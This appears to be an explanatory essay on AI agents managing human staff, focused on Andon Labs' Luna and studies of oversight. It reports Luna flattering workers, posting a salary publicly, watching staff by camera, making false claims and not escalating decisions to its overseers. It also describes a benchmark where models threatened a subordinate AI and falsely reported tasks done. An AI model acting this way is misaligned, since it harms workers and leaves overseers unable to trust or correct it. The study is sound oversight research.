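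The agent's tendency to agree makes its agreement nearly useless to an overseer as a second opinion. Suppose an overseer suspects that a worker should be dismissed and asks the agent about it. If the agent would respond by recommending dismissal whether or not the worker deserved it, its answer adds no information, however well argued. But the overseer feels more confident and has a written justification from the system he was supposed to be checking.

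The worker is even worse off. For months, Luna told the worker that lateness was fine, but this leniency gave no real protection because it lasted only until the overseer asked a question. A formal consequence followed. A stricter manager who complained on the third late morning would have been less pleasant but easier to predict.

### Whether the leniency is a fault

The Indian Express reports that Petersson told TIME a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner, and that Felix Carson, who works at the shop, agreed. They may well be right, but no human manager ran a comparable shop, so both men were comparing Luna with bosses they remember or imagine. Entrepreneur reports that Carson's colleague Kaia Rivera called Luna probably the most lenient boss she had ever had, but Rivera is 22 and may not have had many others.

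The perfect approval rate for leave is also weaker evidence than it looks. A fairly easy-going human manager who refuses one request in 20 would have about a 26 per cent chance of approving 26 in a row (0.95²⁶), if the requests are independent of each other. For a manager who refuses one in ten, the chance is about 6 per cent. The record is enough to rule out a strict manager, but not to tell an agent that never refuses from a human who seldom does. The graduation case is what sets Luna apart, because many human managers would have refused a request that closed the shop.

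The staff's behaviour also affects the counts. They knew they were part of an experiment and that Andon Labs guaranteed their pay, so they may have asked for more, or worried less about being late, than they would under an ordinary boss. Workers who learn that the answer is always yes may also start to make requests they would not have made before. One worker probably accounts for most of the 27 late arrivals, so they are not 27 independent tests of how Luna handles lateness.

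Petersson told the New York Times that the experiment shows businesses shouldn't give AI full control, but he welcomed the priority that the agents gave to employees' well-being, according to Entrepreneur. There is a reasonable case for his view, since software has more often treated workers too harshly than too kindly. A gift shop loses little by closing for a quiet hour, and a worker who doesn't speed to work is less likely to crash. An undeserved day off is also far easier to correct than an undeserved dismissal.

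The cost of leniency to the business is hard to establish. Mint reports that TIME attributed the fall in the shop's bank balance partly to lenient management. But five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly the whole fall of about $39,000, which suggests that leniency need not have cost much. This is not conclusive, because the account also took in sales and may not have paid the rent.

But a manager who cared about the staff would do more than approve requests. In a post under Luna's name on Andon Market's blog, the agent claims that if a worker's performance became a problem, it would "work with them first". When a worker was late, though, Luna only offered reassurance. It seems never to have asked whether the bus was unreliable or the shift started too early. The workers' descriptions fit inattention at least as well as care. One told Pirate Wires, for its article *the first human fired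 by ai*, that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". Carson told TIME that working for an AI boss was "nauseating", though he too found Luna lenient.

An agent may also be lenient because it forgets. "No worries" is a good answer to a first late arrival, but an agent that has lost its record of the previous ten will treat the eleventh as a first, and its leniency will look like a deliberate policy. Luna must have known about each delay when it replied, so forgetting can't explain the warmth of any one message, but it may explain why the messages never changed.

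Each explanation predicts something different when an experimenter changes one part of the situation.

| Change to the situation | People-pleasing | Concern for staff | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker asks for something that would harm the worker | Approves | Refuses or offers an alternative | Approves only if it has lost the relevant rule |
| A colleague who would bear the cost speaks instead | Sides with the colleague | Gives much the same answer | Gives much the same answer |
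| The full record and the policy are in view | Still reassures | Talks to the worker about the cause | Applies the policy |

The first test has a partial result. Luna approved one worker's request to work every day for a month, but when Andon Labs replayed the request 21 times on various models, about two-thirds of the runs refused, mostly out of concern about exhaustion, Huxiu reports. Plain people-pleasing would have produced approvals, so most of the runs support the explanation that the models act out of concern for workers, while Luna's own decision and the remaining third do not. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one", according to LobsterBlog. That describes people-pleasing, but a model asked to explain a mistake also tends to write what its critic would like to read.

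*ELEPHANT* ran the second test on chatbots, which often sided with whoever was speaking. Andon Labs could easily run it on managers by replaying the graduation request with a message from the colleague who would have to cover the shift. On the third test, Luna proposed a warning once it had its policy in front of it, which suggests that it had forgotten the policy earlier. But it found the policy because an overseer told it to look, and that instruction was also a hint that something was wrong.

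Both explanations may be true. Luna may have tried to please the worker in each message and also forgotten the total. These problems need different remedies. Better records would fix the forgetting but would not stop Luna from reassuring workers too readily. A firmer model might fix that, but be less kind when kindness was right. Petersson expects models to become firmer. According to The Indian Express, he told TIME that developers are increasingly training them "to be more ruthless and to follow goals". Overseers used to checking for undeserved days off would then need to check for unfair refusals.

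## What an AI manager can do to workers without asking anyone

Even an AI manager that approves every day off can watch its staff through a camera, tell workers what a colleague earns and write new rules overnight. Luna, the AI manager at Andon Market, could do all of this because Andon Labs gave it the tools to run a shop, and most of those tools also affect the people who work there.

### How a tool becomes authority

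An AI manager gets its authority from the list of tools in its scaffold, whereas a human manager gets it from a job title and a contract, and usually has someone explain what the job doesn't include. If the AI manager has a tool for messaging staff, it can message them at midnight, regardless of its job description.

In the blog post under the name of its AI agent, Luna, Andon Market says the agent's tools include the bank account, purchasing, email, Slack, a phone system, hiring and scheduling. Luna can also check the security cameras and edit the staff handbook. These are ordinary tools for running a shop, but they give the agent power over workers as well as stock.

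| Tool | Why an owner would grant it | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Company card | To buy stock | Buying equipment that monitors staff |
| Staff messaging | To give instructions | Contacting workers at night, or telling colleagues something private |
| Security cameras | To deter theft | Watching how a worker spends a quiet hour |
| Staff handbook | To record the shop's rules | Making something an offence that was allowed yesterday |
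| Job postings and interviews | To fill vacancies | Deciding what applicants learn about their future boss |

According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Petersson told Business Insider that Luna had no direction on what the shop should be beyond its budget and the aim of turning a profit. A budget restricts only actions that cost money, and looking at a camera or posting a message is free. The profit aim doesn't forbid anything either. A camera check that might prevent the theft of a mug serves that aim, and the worker's discomfort is irrelevant to it unless it affects sales. Any restraint has to come from the model's training or from more specific instructions.

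Andon Labs did mean to give Luna a lot of power. Y Combinator's profile *Andon Labs* gives the company's aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". The company therefore intended Luna to hire people and set their hours, but surely not to tell the whole team what one of them earns. Luna could do that because it had pay information, which it needed for hiring, and could post in Slack, which it needed for giving instructions. Each permission is sensible by itself, and the risk comes from having both. An owner who approves tools one at a time can easily miss such combinations. Going from five tools to ten raises the number of possible pairs from 10 to 45.

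An agent can also use one power to acquire another. News Anyway reports that Luna arranged the installation of an ADT security system at the shop. If the cameras it checks came with that system, then its permission to buy things gave it a way to watch staff that the owner never had to approve separately. The lab evidently knew about the installation, because Leah Stamm, its employee and Luna's main human contact, provided the information.

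Andon Labs kept more control over dismissal. Luna wrote in its blog post that it could "technically" fire employees. In practice, the lab carried out the dismissal Luna recommended, and Luna thought a conversation would be the best way to tell the worker, according to Pirate Wires. News Anyway reports that Petersson told Business Insider the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. That standard is a reasonable minimum, but it allows decisions that are merely careless or unkind.

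### Cameras, wages and private information

Luna reportedly took stills from the shop's cameras and then introduced a stricter rule on phones. The order suggests, but doesn't prove, that the stills led to the rule. Many shops restrict phones, so an overseer who read only the new rule would have little reason to object. Using the cameras this way is more troubling, because staff who think they are there to catch shoplifters may not expect their manager to check on them with the footage. A camera check is also harder to oversee than a message, because it leaves no trace unless the scaffold logs it.

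Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel, Entrepreneur reports, presumably one open to everyone in the shop's Slack. The lab reviews messages only after Luna sends them, so colleagues might have read this one even if an overseer had deleted it within five minutes. The employee should have been the one to decide whether to share the figure, even though knowing what colleagues earn can help workers spot unfair pay.

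In April, Luna was paying the one man on the shop's staff $24 an hour and the two women $22, according to *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star. Over a year of 40-hour weeks, the difference would be $4,160. When the newspaper asked about it, Luna said the man had more experience. It did not explain why it provided no benefits.

The explanation is plausible, since the man, Felix Johnson, told the newspaper he had long worked in retail. (He is apparently the employee TIME calls Felix Carson.) But three employees are too few to distinguish a fair reward for experience from bias against women. Luna also gave its explanation after making the decision, and a language model can write a good reason for a figure it reached in some other way. Andon Labs could test this by replaying the pay decision many times with the men's and women's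 names swapped. If the extra two dollars went to the more experienced applicant every time, Luna's explanation would be much more convincing.

An agent that grants raises on request, as Mona did at the Stockholm café, can also create unequal pay, because a worker who doesn't ask earns less than an equally good one who does.

Overseers had a better chance of catching the pay difference than of catching the salary post, because Andon Labs, as the formal employer, could have compared the hourly rates before the first payday. The difference was still in place when the New York Times asked about it. Andon Labs may have accepted Luna's reason for it or may not have compared the rates.

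### What applicants and outsiders learned

When an applicant remarked during a hiring call that Luna's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. News Anyway writes that Luna "did not always conceal" its nature, which implies that it sometimes did. The calls lasted five to 15 minutes, so an applicant who didn't ask could finish an interview without learning that the boss would be an AI. Someone who knew might turn down the job, or first want to know which human would deal with a complaint.

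The profit goal gives an agent a reason not to disclose that it is an AI. Only a minority of employees in the Allwork.Space survey were comfortable with an AI boss, so a job advertisement that mentioned one would probably attract fewer applicants. A model trained not to lie may still disclose that it is an AI only when someone asks.

Another Andon Labs agent, Bengt, hired a man named Vadim to assemble a gym at the lab's office. In *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, the lab reports that Bengt phoned Vadim with instructions and watched his progress through a camera, but did not tell him about the camera or that it was an AI. Vadim had guessed that Bengt was an AI because it "sounded like a bot", but it is less clear whether he knew about the camera. Bengt paid him ten times the minimum wage. Vadim had no complaints when the lab called him afterwards, but by then the job was over and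 he could no longer refuse to be watched.

The lab treated the missing disclosures as mistakes and promised to ensure disclosure next time. It also pointed out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave, didn't cover how Claude should act as an employer. Developers write such guidance mainly for models that serve users, and a worker managed by an AI isn't quite a user.

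Luna has also made statements that were false or at least doubtful. It offered to send a worker money through Venmo, where it had no account. In its blog post, it said that it owned the shop's results and that there was no "team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". The management logs that TIME saw contradict this, but Luna wrote the post 13 days after the opening, and the lab may have increased its steering later. Even so, the claim was probably too strong when Luna made it, because Petersson said the lab had helped with the lease, and with permits and other legal matters that Luna sometimes struggled with.

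Neither statement shows that Luna meant to deceive anyone. A language model can write confidently about a Venmo account without checking whether the account exists, but a worker who relies on what it wrote loses out either way.

### Threats and false reports in a simulated office

No one seems to have reported Luna or Mona threatening a worker. The Manager Coercion Bench (2026), from the research group Compassion in Machine Learning, tests whether models make threats when a subordinate won't cooperate. The model under test works at an analytics company and needs a simple piece of work, such as a tidied data file, from a colleague called Atlas, which is another AI (normally Claude Haiku 4.5). Only Atlas can do the work, and it faces decommissioning if it fails, but it always politely declines.

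At each turn, the model under test could message Atlas again or report the task as complete or failed. The researchers rated the pressure in each message on a nine-level scale, from rewording the request to threatening Atlas's existence. The instructions did not tell the model to apply pressure. Each of six models tried ten office tasks three times in each version of the test, with at most 12 turns per conversation.

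In the basic version, the model was a coordinator with no authority over Atlas. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations (74 per cent). In a later repeat of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one of 60 conversations.

The 74 per cent may be somewhat inflated. In the basic version, the models labelled their own messages by rung, so they had a list of threats in front of them. When the researchers hid the ladder, the same four models made existential threats in 109 of 240 conversations, or 45 per cent. If the two versions were otherwise alike, seeing the ladder encouraged threats. Telling the models that they were Atlas's manager, with the job unchanged and the ladder still hidden, raised the number to 166 of 240, or 69 per cent.

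The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. DeepSeek mentioned this possibility in its visible reasoning in 10 of 30 conversations, and tended to make its worst threats in those 10. Models that think they are in a test might threaten more freely than they would in a real workplace, or might behave better because they expect someone to read the results.

The results on threats apply only weakly to human workers. Developers train models to be considerate to people, and a model may not treat software with the same care. A manager also can't decommission a person. The nearest equivalent is dismissal, and a human worker can quit, complain or call a lawyer. However, a refusal from Atlas and one from a worker on Slack can look almost identical to the agent. The effect of the manager role probably transfers best, because the researchers changed the model's position and kept Atlas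 the same. Confirming this would require a test with human subordinates, or at least convincing simulations of them.

The findings on deception are more relevant to human oversight because the model was reporting to the people above it. Grok and Gemini falsely claimed in at least 20 of 30 conversations that the work was complete when they had no way to report failure. When they could report it, Grok never made the false claim and Gemini made it once in 30. The other four models never did. Some false reports therefore came from a reporting form that allowed no honest answer, which an owner could easily create by accident.

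The study of status that Burton describes also used language models on both sides. The researchers gave six models higher or lower positions, such as principal and teacher, and generated hundreds of conversations of 10 to 15 exchanges. The lower-ranking agents were also easier to persuade. Some of the harmful requests they followed were mild, such as telling a dirty joke. Anvesh Rao Vijjini of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill thinks the models are copying human conversations in their training data.

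Among Andon Labs' agents, a lead agent directs several sub-agents. If the lead agent in a business like this decides to message a worker at midnight, the sub-agent that has to send the message may be a poor check on that decision.

### How a lenient manager can still be intrusive

A people-pleasing agent can be generous with workers' requests but still careless about things they haven't thought to ask for. An employee whose salary is about to appear in Slack doesn't object because nobody has warned them. If the employee had asked Luna beforehand to keep it private, Luna would very probably have agreed.

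The models were also lenient when people at the two businesses asked for a favour, in this case leave, but harsh when Atlas refused to do necessary work. Mona, which runs on a Gemini model, approved every leave request it received, yet an older Gemini model threatened Atlas in most of its conversations. This comparison is only suggestive because the versions differ. But a model that grants favours easily could still pressure someone who says no, so Mona's record on leave is no evidence of how it would treat a barista who refused to open the café.

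Luna may be milder in both respects, because it has run on both of the models that almost never threatened Atlas. If the owner switched to another developer's model, the new manager might run the shop better but threaten staff who refuse a shift. The workers would have no warning, because the manager would still be called Luna.

### Whether people obey a machine

A manager's instructions matter less if workers feel free to ignore them. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba asked volunteers to rename computer files by hand, in larger and larger batches. When volunteers wanted to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. Twelve of the 14 people with the human kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with six of the 13 with the robot. The robot had less authority than the person, but nearly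 half of its group still finished a tedious task, even though none of them would have lost a job by stopping.

There is little evidence from real companies. In July 2024, Jayani described a comparison of human managers with an AI manager from the company Inspira, run with researchers from three American universities. It included 26 of the 83 employees at Student Marketing Agency, and their boss, Rauma. The researchers split the participants into three groups of about nine, so one person's behaviour could shift a group's result by 11 percentage points. Rauma said the AI manager had reduced his stress and raised productivity. He also felt that he and his staff were now "more equal", perhaps because the software was reminding them to do their work, though his employees might disagree.

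More recent research has asked what people think of an AI boss rather than whether they obey it. HKUST Business Review reported in October 2025 that workers trusted AI managers much less than human ones, even when both made the same decisions. The article bases trust on ability, integrity and benevolence, and rates AI managers higher on the first two, so benevolence is the likely problem. If so, Luna's kind messages might earn it some trust, but they could also make its instructions harder to question.

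Opinions can also change with experience. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, a human or AI manager led teams of three and chose the best performer for an extra award. Participants had no strong preference between the two at first, but their perceptions changed notably during the study. A survey of people who have never had an AI boss may therefore poorly predict how they would feel after a month under one.

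Workers may obey a manager they distrust because it sets their hours, or ignore one they like, as the dismissed worker apparently did. A useful obedience experiment would give an AI manager real control over pay or hours, have it issue an instruction that workers have good reason to refuse, and compare their response with how workers respond to the same instruction from a human manager. There seems to be no such study yet, perhaps because it would be hard to run ethically.

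### What staff knew and what they could refuse

Johnson knew that his boss, Luna, was an AI when he spoke to the New York Times. He took the job even though he thinks the tech industry has been bad for San Francisco, and explained this by saying that life is "full of double standards". He also relies on a housing voucher to stay in the city, so he may not have had many better offers. He said that Luna checked in often and had a kind tone, but that its choice of stock was erratic.

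Staff who object to one of Luna's decisions have some protection, because Andon Labs can overrule the agent and Stamm gave them a human to contact. But the company is also running the experiment, so workers' complaints about Luna go to people who want to see what it will do. Fortune reports that the company says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, but adds "For now" to that assurance.

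The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires wasn't unsettled by his colleague's dismissal. He thought the colleague was unreliable and strange to work with, and he worried more about Luna's failure to make money. He kept his job, though, and the dismissed worker may see the dismissal differently.

Staff at the Stockholm café have corrected their manager, Mona, quite openly. Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were going off. The baristas named the shelf that displays its strangest purchases the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs, as quoted by Willison (2026). Few people would do that to a human boss, so the baristas presumably don't fear Mona much.

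Kaia Rivera, the San Francisco employee who has to "boss the boss", told the New York Times that an AI boss with no humans "wouldn't work from what I'm seeing", Entrepreneur reports. She and the baristas can catch a bad order when the boxes arrive, but they can't object to a still image from a camera if they don't know about it, and an applicant who never hears back can't find out why.

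## Why problems do not reach the human overseer

An AI manager is well placed to report its own doubtful decisions to the overseer because it has considered each one, at least briefly. An overseer who relies on these reports reads a short list instead of a long log, but the list includes only the decisions the agent judged worth reporting.

### What an agent needs in order to ask

To escalate a decision, an agent must recognise that the decision is unusual, estimate how likely it is to be wrong, identify whom to ask and wait for the answer.

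Unusual decisions are hard to recognise because workers phrase unusual requests in ordinary words. "Can I have tomorrow off?" reads the same whether three people are working tomorrow or only one. The agent has to check the rota to find out whether granting the request would close the shop.

To estimate the chance of a mistake, an agent has to look for reasons against an answer it may already have started to write. It also needs the name of a person to ask and a working way to reach them, both of which the owner has to supply.

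An agent that runs only when something triggers it cannot easily wait for the overseer's answer. It must tell the worker something like "I'll check and let you know by six", and the scaffold must run it again when the overseer answers, or at six if no answer has come. If the scaffold doesn't, the worker gets a promise but no decision, which may be worse than a quick refusal.

### When a question is worth the interruption

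An agent should escalate a decision when

p × h × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, h is the chance that a person would correct it if it is wrong, L is the loss that the correction would avoid, and c is the loss caused by interrupting that person. Asking helps only if the agent is wrong and the person corrects it, which happens with probability p × h, so asking avoids an average loss of p × h × L.

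Suppose a worker asks for a day off that would close the shop, and the agent is inclined to agree. There is a 30 per cent chance that agreeing is a mistake, and an 80 per cent chance that the overseer would correct the mistake if asked. A needless closure costs $800, and asking takes 15 minutes of the overseer's time, which costs $15. Asking the overseer is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × $800 = $192, nearly 13 times its cost.

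An overconfident agent that puts p at 0.01 gets $6.40 from the same calculation and doesn't ask. The break-even value of p is 15 ÷ (0.8 × 800), or about 2.3 per cent. An agent that put p at 5 per cent would also be badly overconfident, but it would value the question at $32 and ask. An agent that isn't almost certain about everything is therefore good enough for an owner, even if it doesn't know its error rate precisely.

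The agent can also go wrong on the other quantities.

| The agent's belief | p | h | L | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.3 | 0.8 | $800 | $192 |
| "I'm almost certainly right" | 0.01 | 0.8 | $800 | $6.40 |
| "We won't lose much" | 0.3 | 0.8 | $50 | $12 |
| "The overseer approves everything" | 0.3 | 0.05 | $800 | $12 |

Luna assured a late worker that the shop wasn't missing much, which is an example of the third belief. The fourth belief may be true. If the overseer does let 19 out of 20 mistakes through, silence is correct under the rule, and the overseer is at fault.

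The agent also misses patterns when it applies the rule to one message at a time. Suppose that excusing a late arrival is wrong half the time and costs $20 when it is. Asking about it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × $20 = $8, which is less than the $15 cost of interrupting someone, so the agent is right not to ask. But after the same worker has been late 17 times, the value of asking adds up to $136, and a single question about the lateness would have been well worth $15. To ask it, the agent would have to remember the late arrivals and treat them as one decision about the worker.

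The rule leaves out the chance that the overseer overturns a good decision. In the leave example, if the overseer wrongly overturned one in 20 of the agent's correct decisions at a cost of $200 each, this would add only $7 to the average cost of asking (0.7 × 0.05 × $200), which hardly matters. Putting a dollar value on harm to workers is a bigger problem. Posting a worker's salary in Slack may cost the owner nothing, so an agent that counts only the shop's losses would set L at zero and never ask about it.

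### What Luna takes to its "Board"

In the blog post under Luna's name, Andon Market gives three reasons for going to the Board: broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties". When a checkout tool broke that week, Luna reported it immediately because, it wrote, "I can't work around broken infrastructure." In the same week, it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with artists and changes to employees' schedules, all without a human's approval. Luna listed the schedule changes among the purchases, apparently treating them as similar decisions.

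In a phone interview for Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it asked the Board to approve major strategic decisions, such as changes to store hours, large capital spending and shifts in policy. By that standard, the graduation request should have gone to the Board, since closing for a day is a significant change to store hours. Luna apparently decided it alone. It may have taken "store hours" to mean the regular opening times and treated the graduation as a leave request, and so not seen that the rule applied.

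Luna also said that Leah Stamm handles financial operations and some approvals at Andon Labs, and that two others handle infrastructure and systems. It named nobody for staff matters, although the lab is the workers' legal employer. When the interviewer asked whom the workers would bargain with if they formed a union, Luna named itself, as "the owner and operator". It said it would consult a labour attorney but did not mention the Board. The question was hypothetical, so the answer is weak evidence of what Luna would do, but an agent that believes it is the employer has little reason to look for another.

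The overseers had also told Luna to ask less. According to Luna, it had been too cautious about pricing and stock early on, and Stamm told it to "do the analysis, make the call, don't defer everything". This was sensible advice for those decisions. But if Luna saved it as a general lesson, the note would apply equally to decisions about a worker's hours, because nothing in the wording limits it to pricing and stock. An owner who wants fewer questions about stock should specify that the advice covers only those questions.

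These descriptions are much weaker evidence than a log of Luna's messages to the Board would be, but they are close to the answer an overseer would get by asking Luna how it decides.

### Why a broken tool gets reported and a bad rota does not

When a checkout tool fails, the agent knows from the error message that something is wrong, and it can't finish the task without help. In the rule, p is then close to 1, and waiting loses almost nothing because the work has already stopped.

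A bad staffing decision normally goes through smoothly. The agent changes the rota, the scheduling software confirms the change, and the worker says thank you. Both responses make the decision look right, but the software has checked only that the shift fits into the calendar, and the worker is just saying that they like the answer. A colleague who would object may not hear about the change until the next day.

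Whether a problem produces an error message seems to matter more than its subject, because some technical limits at the shop went unreported too. Luna can receive phone calls but can't make them, yet its voice agent, Wren, promised customers that it would call back. Neither making nor breaking a promise produces an error message. In the interview, the journalist pointed out that Luna had promised to call him and hadn't. Luna apologised and blamed its own briefing of Wren, Sherwood News reports. Luna also kept reordering bottled water without asking whether the shop needed it, and it was Stamm who questioned the orders. The supplier presumably delivered the water every time, so the orders would have produced no error message either.

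Luna did promptly report the worker who left the shop empty, but a message and a camera image had made that problem hard to miss. According to Mint, Luna had earlier excused the same worker for opening the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. The shop was empty then too. The Board had already approved letting the worker go by the time Luna reported the second incident, since Luna wrote in its report that the incident "reinforces the separation already greenlit". Adding evidence for a decision that overseers have already approved is much easier than raising a problem they don't know about, and much less useful to them.

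### A month without a day off

One employee asked to work every day in May, and Luna agreed. According to LobsterBlog, the employee was saving for a car. The arrangement helped Luna fill shifts and offered the worker more money, so neither had a reason to object. An experienced manager would probably have hesitated anyway, because people rarely work 31 days in a row and employment law often regulates it.

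Accounts disagree on whether the approval was illegal. LobsterBlog claims that Luna violated California labour law, while The Hustle writes that it "nearly broke labor laws". California's Labor Code entitles employees to one day's rest in seven and forbids an employer to "cause" them to work more than six days in seven. In *Mendoza v. Nordstrom* (2017), the state's supreme court held that an employer may let a worker choose to work on the seventh day. The employer must make sure the worker knows about the right to rest and must not encourage the worker to give it up. The court also counted the seven days within each fixed workweek. The law exempts people who never work more than six hours a day.

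A worker who volunteers can therefore lawfully work without a day off, and LobsterBlog's claim is too strong without more facts. Luna's approval would be lawful if the worker knew about the day of rest and Luna stayed neutral. If nobody had told the worker about it, the lab, as the employer, could have broken the law even if the worker wanted the shifts. The lab would normally also owe overtime pay for the seventh day.

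Luna probably knew enough to spot the issue. When Sherwood News asked how it would treat a pregnant applicant, it answered at once that federal and California law barred it from holding the pregnancy against her. But that question was obviously a test for discrimination. The request for May was about a worker's savings and nobody mentioned the law, so Luna would have had to think of the law unprompted.

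In Andon Labs' replays of the request, the models refused in two-thirds of runs, mostly because of the risk of overwork rather than because of the law. This concern is decent but an unreliable safeguard. A worker could have answered it by saying they felt fine and needed the money, and the models might then have agreed without telling the worker about the right to rest.

The refusals weren't clearly right, either. A worker who knows about the day of rest may give it up, so a flat refusal can cost someone money they were entitled to earn. The best response was probably to tell the worker about the right and ask the lab, as the legal employer, before changing the rota. An agent could do this without knowing the Labor Code, as long as it suspected that a rule might exist. The split between approvals and refusals doesn't measure how many runs would have asked, so a replay that offered "ask the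 Board" as a third answer would test escalation better.

Someone at Andon Labs evidently noticed the approval, because the lab went on to test it. It is unclear how they noticed, which matters because each possible way of detecting the problem has different gaps. The lab's automatic monitor would have caught the approval only if Luna's standing instructions covered rest days or employment law. Payroll would have shown the extra hours only after the worker had worked them.

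A review of old messages could also have found it. In its 2025 safety report on its vending agents, Andon Labs described periodically exporting an agent's history in overlapping chunks and asking a reasoning model to look for misbehaviour. The overlap helps the model follow conversations that span chunks. But a friendly approval of extra shifts doesn't look much like misbehaviour, and a review in June is too late for a worker who needed a rest in May. If The Hustle's "nearly" is accurate, somebody caught the problem early enough to prevent a breach, without Luna asking them.

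### How well an agent knows when it is wrong

The escalation rule depends on the agent's estimate of p. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90 in 100 of the decisions it rates as 90 per cent certain should be right. When a model writes that it is 99 per cent sure, it produces that number the same way it produces the rest of its reply, and the number may not match how often it is right.

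Developers can make this worse without meaning to. Suppose a test gives an agent one point for completing a task correctly and nothing for a wrong answer or a question. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by going ahead and zero by asking, so training on these scores would teach it never to ask. If the test also took away a point for each wrong answer, going ahead would score p(right) − p(wrong) on average, which is better than asking only if the agent is more likely to be right than wrong.

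An owner can check an agent's calibration by having someone judge a sample of its decisions without seeing its confidence. Luna and Mona approved 26 leave requests between them. If 30 per cent of such approvals were mistakes, the chance of finding none in 26 would be about one in 10,000 (0.7²⁶), so even this small sample would expose a grossly overconfident agent. It is too small to establish whether the error rate is above 2.3 per cent, the point at which asking becomes worthwhile in the invented case, because at that rate a sample of 26 would contain no mistakes more than half the time. The reviewer also has to decide independently what counts as a mistake, since the agent's own records would show 26 requests granted and 26 satisfied workers.

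Disagreement between repeated runs is another good sign that a person should look at a request. The replays of the May request split roughly 14 to 7, but Luna answered only once, so it had no such sign. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, though. All the runs in the hiring case recommended the applicant with the jumbled CV, so a rule that escalated only when runs disagreed would have let that recommendation through. The lab's replays also used several models, and repeated runs of one model would probably disagree less.

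Public descriptions of agents rarely explain when an agent should stop for a person. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) searched 63 public documents about agents for the parts of the scaffold that would let someone check or correct an agent's actions. Forty-six of the documents were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

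| Feature | Documents that clearly showed it (of 63) |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent does | 37 |
| Where the agent stops for a check | 6 |
| Whether the checker is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so six in 63 is strikingly few. But they measured only what the documents disclose. A company may have good rules for when its agent must ask and not publish them, so we can't tell from the audit how often agents fail to ask. The audit does suggest that a shop owner looking for good rules to copy will find much more advice on connecting an agent to the rota than on when the agent shouldn't change it.

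### When an agent asks too often

Making the agent ask about everything would keep it from staying silent about problems, but it would also overload the overseer. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. The result is rubber-stamp review, in which the overseer formally approves actions but almost never changes the outcome. Shi and DiFranzo recommend saving human attention for actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, decisions with high uncertainty, and actions that affect someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. They also point out that a check after the agent has sent a message or made a payment comes too late.

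Nearly everything an AI manager does to its staff deserves attention by the last of those criteria, because the workers don't set its task. That would produce too many questions even in a small shop, so uncertainty and reversibility have to narrow the list. A shift swap that both workers want is easy to undo, but a month of shifts affects one person's health and can't be undone once worked.

Asking too many questions lowers h in the escalation rule. Suppose the overseer has an hour a day for the agent's questions. If there are four, the overseer can spend 15 minutes on each and corrects 80 per cent of the mistakes. With 40 questions, that falls to 90 seconds each, and an overseer who has approved the first 30 without finding anything wrong might correct 5 per cent. The request that would close the shop is among the 40, but asking about it is now worth only $12. The shop will probably close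 even though the agent followed the rule for that request.

A question therefore costs more than the $15 of time it takes. If one more trivial question lowers h by 0.01 for ten serious questions, each with p at 0.3 and L at $800, it adds $24 to the cost (10 × 0.01 × 0.3 × $800). An agent that counts only the overseer's time will ask too many questions, while too much trust in its own judgment has the opposite effect.

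Rubber-stamp review can also turn the first kind of agent into the second. Suppose the agent's record of its questions shows that the overseer approved all of the last 40. The agent could reasonably conclude that its judgement is excellent and that it should stop asking, but the record would be the same if the overseer had read none of them. The agent sees only how often someone corrects it, which depends on p × h, so it can't tell whether it makes few mistakes or the overseer misses them. The owner could find out by having a second person carefully review a few of the 40.

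## Why human overseers miss errors they could have caught

An overseer who has the facts on the screen, the power to say no and the intention to do the job well can still approve a bad decision. Psychologists have studied this failure since the 1940s, when they tested people who watched for radar signals. Recent experiments have tested people who check the output of AI systems. None of the people tested oversaw an AI manager, so the findings apply to a shop like Andon Market only by inference.

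### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake, according to a research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In both cases, relying on the machine saves effort, since checking means redoing some of the work. People may also believe that the machine's judgment is better than their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

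Researchers can isolate errors of commission by asking people for an answer, showing them contrary advice from a machine and counting how often they switch to a wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this method to compare people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of cases and the other in 3.9 per cent. These rates are low, perhaps because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. An overseer usually sees an AI manager's recommendation before forming their own answer.

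Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a much larger effect in hiring. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online, who had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Choosing three therefore meant favouring one side, and the researchers varied which side a simulated AI recommended. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

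| AI recommendations | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 75% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 25% |
| Only the White candidates | 90% |
| Only the other qualified candidates | 9% |

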